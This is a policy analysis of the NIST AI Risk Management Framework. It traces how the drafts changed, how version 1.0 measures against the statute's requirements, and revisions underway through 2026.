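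The Information Technology Industry Council was pleased that the second draft had incorporated some of its earlier feedback. The council had repeatedly asked for more on what happens after deployment, and version 1.0 has new subcategories on monitoring systems in use, communicating incidents and retiring systems safely.

Avanade had less success objecting to two terms in the list of characteristics, both of which NIST kept. The company argued that accountability belongs to people and organizations, not to AI systems, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounds like a marketing slogan.

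The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2022), applauded NIST's efforts to seek and incorporate feedback, including in its revisions to the initial draft. Version 1.0 then strengthened some provisions for the people whom AI systems evaluate and weakened another. NIST added a subcategory on ways for them to report problems and appeal a system's decisions, and it broadened the test for "computational bias" to cover fairness and bias in general. But it weakened the subcategory on consulting affected communities. The second draft called for organizations to consult them, while version 1.0 calls for this only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance," so a company with a high tolerance for risk could decide not to consult them.

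### Severe but unlikely harms

The treatment of catastrophic risk changed in every version. In the concept paper, NIST used AI effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as its example of what makes these risks hard to evaluate. To deal with possible catastrophes, NIST recommended managing the total risk from many unlikely but serious events. If each of a thousand systems has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous failure, each looks fairly safe, but one would expect about one disaster overall. NIST also recommended ensuring "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems," meaning that such systems do what people intend, and wrote that the findings of the Map function should inform decisions to stop development or refrain from deployment.

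In the initial draft, NIST dropped both recommendations and the word "catastrophic." It left a confusing sentence that described some risks as having a low probability in the short term but "a high likelihood for adverse impacts." NIST kept the idea that some systems should not exist, writing that where the risks are unacceptable, the question is whether anyone should design, develop or deploy the system "at all." Under one subcategory of the Map function, a system's benefits should also outweigh its risks, ideally in the judgment of an independent third party.

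In the second draft NIST brought back "catastrophic" and for the first time recommended a halt in so many words. Barrett and colleagues asked it to keep the passage. They pointed out that an existing NIST guide to assessing security risks already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect," so the idea was not new to the agency. NIST kept the passage in version 1.0 but edited it:

| | Second draft | Version 1.0 |
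|---|---|---|
| When it applies | "In some cases where an AI system presents the highest risk" | "In cases where an AI system presents unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Examples | "negative impacts are imminent"; "severe harms are actually occurring"; "catastrophic risks are present" | "significant negative impacts are imminent"; the other two unchanged |
| What to do | "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" | Unchanged |
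| Until when | "until risks can be sufficiently mitigated" | "until risks can be sufficiently managed" |

Replacing "highest" with "unacceptable" is an improvement, because every organization has a system that presents its highest risk, even if that risk is small. NIST also added "such as" before the examples, so other situations can justify a halt too. The last edit, from mitigating risks to managing them, arguably weakens the passage. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but managing it can also mean transferring or accepting it, both of which NIST lists as possible responses in the Core. An organization could claim to have managed a risk that is as large as before, although "sufficiently" makes this claim harder to defend.

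The passage also moved from the section on risk tolerance in the second draft to a new section on prioritization in version 1.0. Avanade had objected to the second draft that priorities come from measuring risks, not from tolerance. Tolerance still matters, however, because NIST does not define "catastrophic" or "unacceptable" and leaves it to organizations to set a reasonable tolerance where no law or guideline does so.

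NIST never restored the advice on total risk and on aligning advanced systems. The halt is also missing from the Core, the part that organizations are most likely to work through item by item. The closest subcategories in version 1.0 call for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, evidence that the remaining risk is within the organization's tolerance, and a way to deactivate systems that do not behave as intended. NIST removed the subcategory that called for benefits to outweigh risks, so organizations now only have to examine and document the potential benefits and costs.

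## Version 1.0 measured against the law

NIST launched version 1.0 at an event on January 26, 2023. MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, described the framework as a "flexible but structured and measurable approach" to AI risks that should suit any AI technology. Don Graves, the deputy secretary of commerce, hoped it would speed up innovation while advancing civil rights. Alondra Nelson of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called NIST's work a "cornerstone" of the Biden administration's thinking on technology.

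Frank Lucas, a sponsor of H.R. 6216 and by then chairman of the House science committee, also spoke, saying he expected the framework to help the country stay at the forefront of AI. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, congratulated NIST but doubted that voluntary standards could deal with every risk. She pointed out that an AI system that finds security flaws almost perfectly can also launch attacks, so the government would have to consider "what is not going to be permitted at all," according to Federal News Network.

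All of these speakers worked for the administration that produced the framework or the committee that oversees NIST, so their praise is weak evidence of how companies and critics received it. Later in 2023, Tabassi told two House subcommittees in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* that the framework was "exceptionally well-received nationally and internationally" and that organizations in the US and abroad were adopting it. But she led NIST's AI program and was describing her own agency's work. The comments on the drafts are better evidence of outside opinion, although they predate the final text.

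Adoption also would not show that the framework works. Graves told the audience that the key question was whether using it would lead to more trustworthy AI. In section 4 of version 1.0, NIST left that question to future evaluations.

Several companion documents came with the framework or soon after:

- **The Playbook** suggests actions for reaching the outcomes in the Core. NIST had published a first draft in August 2022. It took comments on the launch edition until February 27, 2023, and planned a new edition every six months after an update that spring.
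- **The Roadmap** lists ten priorities for further work.
- **The Crosswalks** match parts of the framework with parts of other documents.
- **The Resource Center**, a website that NIST opened on March 30, 2023, has a glossary and a page of examples of how organizations use the framework.

### The six requirements

Section 5301(c) introduces its requirements with the words "the framework shall," so on a strict reading the framework itself has to meet them. A more generous reading would also count what the companion documents contain toward the requirements. NIST gave this reading some support by using a single version number for "the AI RMF and its companion documents."

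| Requirement | Result | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards, practices and processes for trustworthy AI | Met in outline; the Playbook adds detail | Section 5 |
| 2. Definitions of the twelve aspects | Met for ten; missing for ethics and verification | Sections 3.1 to 3.7 |
| 3. Case studies of implementation | Not met in the framework; examples came later, online | Roadmap and Resource Center |
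| 4. Alignment with international standards, "as appropriate" | Met; NIST planned further work | Executive summary, sections 1.1 and 3 |
| 5. Voluntary consensus standards and best practices | Met for definitions, less so for methods | Sections 1.1, 2 and 3 |
| 6. No required products or services | Met | Throughout |

The first requirement covers developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks, and the Core has outcomes for all three. For example, organizations should consider a system's social effects when designing it (Map), test it for each trustworthiness characteristic (Measure), and plan responses to the most important risks (Manage).

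The Core specifies outcomes but not methods for achieving them. Measure 2.11 calls for organizations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it does not suggest a test, and none of the 72 subcategories names a technical standard. NIST probably still met the requirement, because the statute's list includes "guidelines," which the Core clearly provides. NIST also had a good reason for not going further, acknowledging in section 1.2.1 that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness. In the Roadmap, it planned to work with others to develop benchmarks and standardized evaluation methods.

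NIST easily met the sixth requirement. Version 1.0 does not require any product, and NIST states in a notice at the front that naming a commercial product is not an endorsement.

### The twelve aspects of trustworthiness

Congress asked for "common definitions and characterizations" of twelve aspects. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* defines eight of them, describes two without defining them, and leaves out the other two:

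| Aspect | Treatment in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates |
| Interpretability | The meaning of a system's output, given what the system is for |
| Transparency | How much information about a system and its output is available to the people interacting with it |
| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
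| Privacy | Norms and practices that help protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity |
| Security | Keeping a system confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorized access and use |
| Robustness | Maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances |
| Validation | Confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific use |
| Fairness | Described as including "concerns for equality and equity," but not defined |
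| Bias | Divided into three categories, but not defined |
| Verification | No definition |
| Ethics | No definition |

NIST wrote that fairness is hard to define because ideas of it differ among cultures and may change with the application. It did explain that balanced predictions across demographic groups are not enough, since a system that makes them might still be unfair because people with disabilities cannot use it. NIST also described three categories of bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, and human-cognitive bias affects how people interpret a system's output. NIST can argue that these descriptions are the "characterizations" Congress asked for.

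NIST's final list of characteristics combines several aspects under shared headings. Fairness is grouped with bias, for example, and robustness comes under "valid and reliable." Combining them loses little, because most still have their own definitions. NIST also added a simple distinction between three of them. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what that means for the user. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, for instance, the applicant might learn that a model was involved, how it calculates scores, and why this score was too low.

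Verification appears mostly in the phrase "test, evaluation, verification, and validation," which NIST used for testing in general. The lack of a definition matters because a system can match its specification and still be wrong for its purpose, so organizations need to check both. The omission was probably an oversight, since NIST took its definition of validation from the quality management standard ISO 9000, which also defines verification.

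The omission of ethics looks more deliberate, since NIST had already left it out of the RFI. In version 1.0, NIST treated ethics as something that organizations bring to the framework from outside. For example, it wrote that testing can show how a system compares with "technical, societal, legal, and ethical standards or norms," and that advocacy groups and affected communities can help set ethical limits on a system's operation. It came closest to defining ethics in the executive summary, where it quoted international standards on social responsibility and on the "professional responsibility" of people who build AI.

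This approach is reasonable for a technical agency, which has no special authority to settle moral questions. Still, Congress named ethics in the law and used the word "shall," and NIST could have characterized the subject without taking sides, as it did with fairness. Adding the missing terms to the Resource Center's glossary would help readers but would satisfy the law only under the generous reading.

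### The missing case studies

Version 1.0 has no case studies. In section 6, NIST mentioned a hiring Profile and a fair housing Profile as examples of what someone might write, but included neither.

NIST listed case studies sixth among the ten priorities in the Roadmap. They were to describe how a single organization or sector had used the framework, what problems it met, how it solved them, and how much time and money it needed. They would have helped companies decide whether to adopt the framework. But NIST treated them as optional, although the statute required them. It introduced all ten priorities as work that it "could" do with others, or that others could do without it, and wrote that its own involvement would depend partly on resources.

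Version 1.0 could not have included case studies of its own final text, but organizations could have tried out the draft of March 2022, ten months earlier. NIST's main page for the framework now directs readers to the Resource Center for examples of organizations "building on and using" it. These examples may satisfy the purpose of the requirement if they include problems as well as successes. But they are outside the framework, so on the strict reading NIST has not met the requirement.

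### Standards that were still being written

NIST aligned much of its vocabulary with international standards. It adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and its definition of an AI system from the OECD and from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terms. It took its definitions of safety, reliability, accuracy and robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, published in 2022. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary consensus standards, so using them helps meet the fifth requirement as well as the fourth. NIST also included some industry practices, such as having someone other than a model's builders check it.

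Alignment on methods was harder, because some of the most relevant standards had not been published yet. The Roadmap lists ISO/IEC 42001, on how organizations manage AI, as a draft international standard and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the effects of AI systems, as a new proposal. NIST could not align with a proposal, and a draft might still change after NIST had aligned with it. Instead, NIST made alignment the first priority in the Roadmap and planned more crosswalks to related standards. This met the requirement, because Congress asked for alignment only "as appropriate," but a crosswalk shows where two documents correspond without removing their differences.

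### Twenty-five days after the deadline

NIST released version 1.0 25 days after the two-year deadline, which fell on January 1, 2023.

Missing the January 1 deadline probably did not break the law, because Congress required only that the director "shall work to develop" a framework by then. NIST had already published two drafts and held three workshops by that date, so it had been working on one. The sentence in the U.S. Code also applies the deadline to the duty to "periodically update" the framework, which nobody can complete by a fixed date. This suggests that Congress did not write the deadline as a strict cutoff for a finished document.

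The argument that NIST was late depends on the purpose of the deadline. If NIST could meet the deadline just by working on the framework, it could have worked for ten years without publishing anything, which is surely not what Congress wanted. Even on this view, the delay was under four weeks, and subsection (c) has no penalty for lateness. Lofgren congratulated NIST at the launch for "following through on what Congress asked you to do."

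### Updates since 2023

The duty to update the framework is just as loosely worded, because "work to" may apply to updating as well as developing. At the front of version 1.0, NIST promised regular reviews, including one with formal input from the AI community by 2028. A major revision would change the first digit of the version number, and a minor one the second.

NIST has not issued a version 1.1 or 2.0. Its main addition to the framework is a Profile for generative AI, released on July 26, 2024. The Profile identifies risks particular to generative AI and proposes ways to manage them. It does not change the text of version 1.0.

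NIST (2025) stated that it developed the Profile partly to fulfill President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. However, work on the Profile had begun before the order was issued. Tabassi testified that NIST set up a working group for it in June 2023, which attracted about 1,000 participants. The Profile also applies a framework that Congress had required, so it did not depend on the executive order alone. NIST still lists the Profile on the framework's main page.

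The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* page. The notice states that a revised version is "in progress."

NIST continued to build on the existing text in 2026, releasing a concept note on April 7 for a Profile on AI in critical infrastructure. The Profile is meant to guide operators toward specific ways of managing risk. The framework's main page still offers version 1.0 for download, with a note that it "is being revised."

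A new White House naming rule may also affect the next version. On September 29, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency updated the day after the order, still lists the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework."

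As of early December 2026, NIST is revising version 1.0 but has not published a replacement or a draft for comment.

A House bill would give the framework more force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), dated March 3 and sponsored by Ted Lieu, would direct NIST to write standards, including minimum requirements, for AI systems that federal agencies use, except in national security. The standards would have to be consistent with the framework where practicable, and when they were ready, NIST would send them to the secretary of commerce, who would issue them. The bill defines the framework as the 2023 document "or any successor document," so a revision could also affect federal requirements.

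### Changes directed by the White House

NIST would remove little from Version 1.0 if it followed the list of requested deletions literally. The document does not mention misinformation or climate change. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear in the third category of Govern, which calls for organizations to prioritize them in managing AI risks. They also appear in an appendix, which lists experts in these subjects among the people who help design AI systems.

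A broader reading of the list could affect much more of Version 1.0, which recommends demographically diverse teams in several places, refers to "equity" in its description of fairness, and has a subcategory on the environmental impact of AI models. NIST could remove the environmental subcategory without breaching section 5301(c), which does not mention the environment. It could not drop fairness or bias, because Congress named both in the statute and a White House plan cannot override it.

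One argument for letting the White House direct changes is that NIST belongs to the executive branch, which is led by an elected president, while nobody elected the organizations that filed comments. NIST asked those organizations for advice but never promised to follow it. The White House also had some influence on the first version. Nelson said at the launch that her office and NIST had been "linking arms" on shared priorities, and NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* states that the framework reflects principles from a December 2020 order, issued during President Trump's first term. Supporters of the deletions could also argue that a guide meant for every organization should avoid politically disputed goals that Congress did not include.

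The case against the deletions is mainly about process. In an appendix to version 1.0, NIST wrote that the framework should be "regularly updated through an open, transparent process" to which all stakeholders can contribute. The White House chose the deletions in its Action Plan before anyone had commented on them. Section 5302 still requires NIST to seek outside input when it updates the framework under section 5301, but that input means less if NIST has already settled the outcome. NIST also gave a practical reason for diverse teams, which is that they make hidden assumptions easier to notice. It cited no evidence for this in the framework, but commenters could supply some or challenge the claim if NIST asked them.

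Frequent political changes to the framework could also make it less useful. Organizations adopt it voluntarily, and a company that has built its policies around version 1.0 may be reluctant to rewrite them for each new administration. This objection applies equally to additions by a future administration and deletions by the current one.

NIST could answer much of the criticism by publishing a draft and taking comments, as it has done with other recent work. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants on managing AI incidents, another subject from the Action Plan, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) opened a draft guide to attacks on AI systems for public comment until December 18. A similar comment period for the framework would let organizations that use the affected passages explain what they would lose, though the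 White House could still get its deletions.
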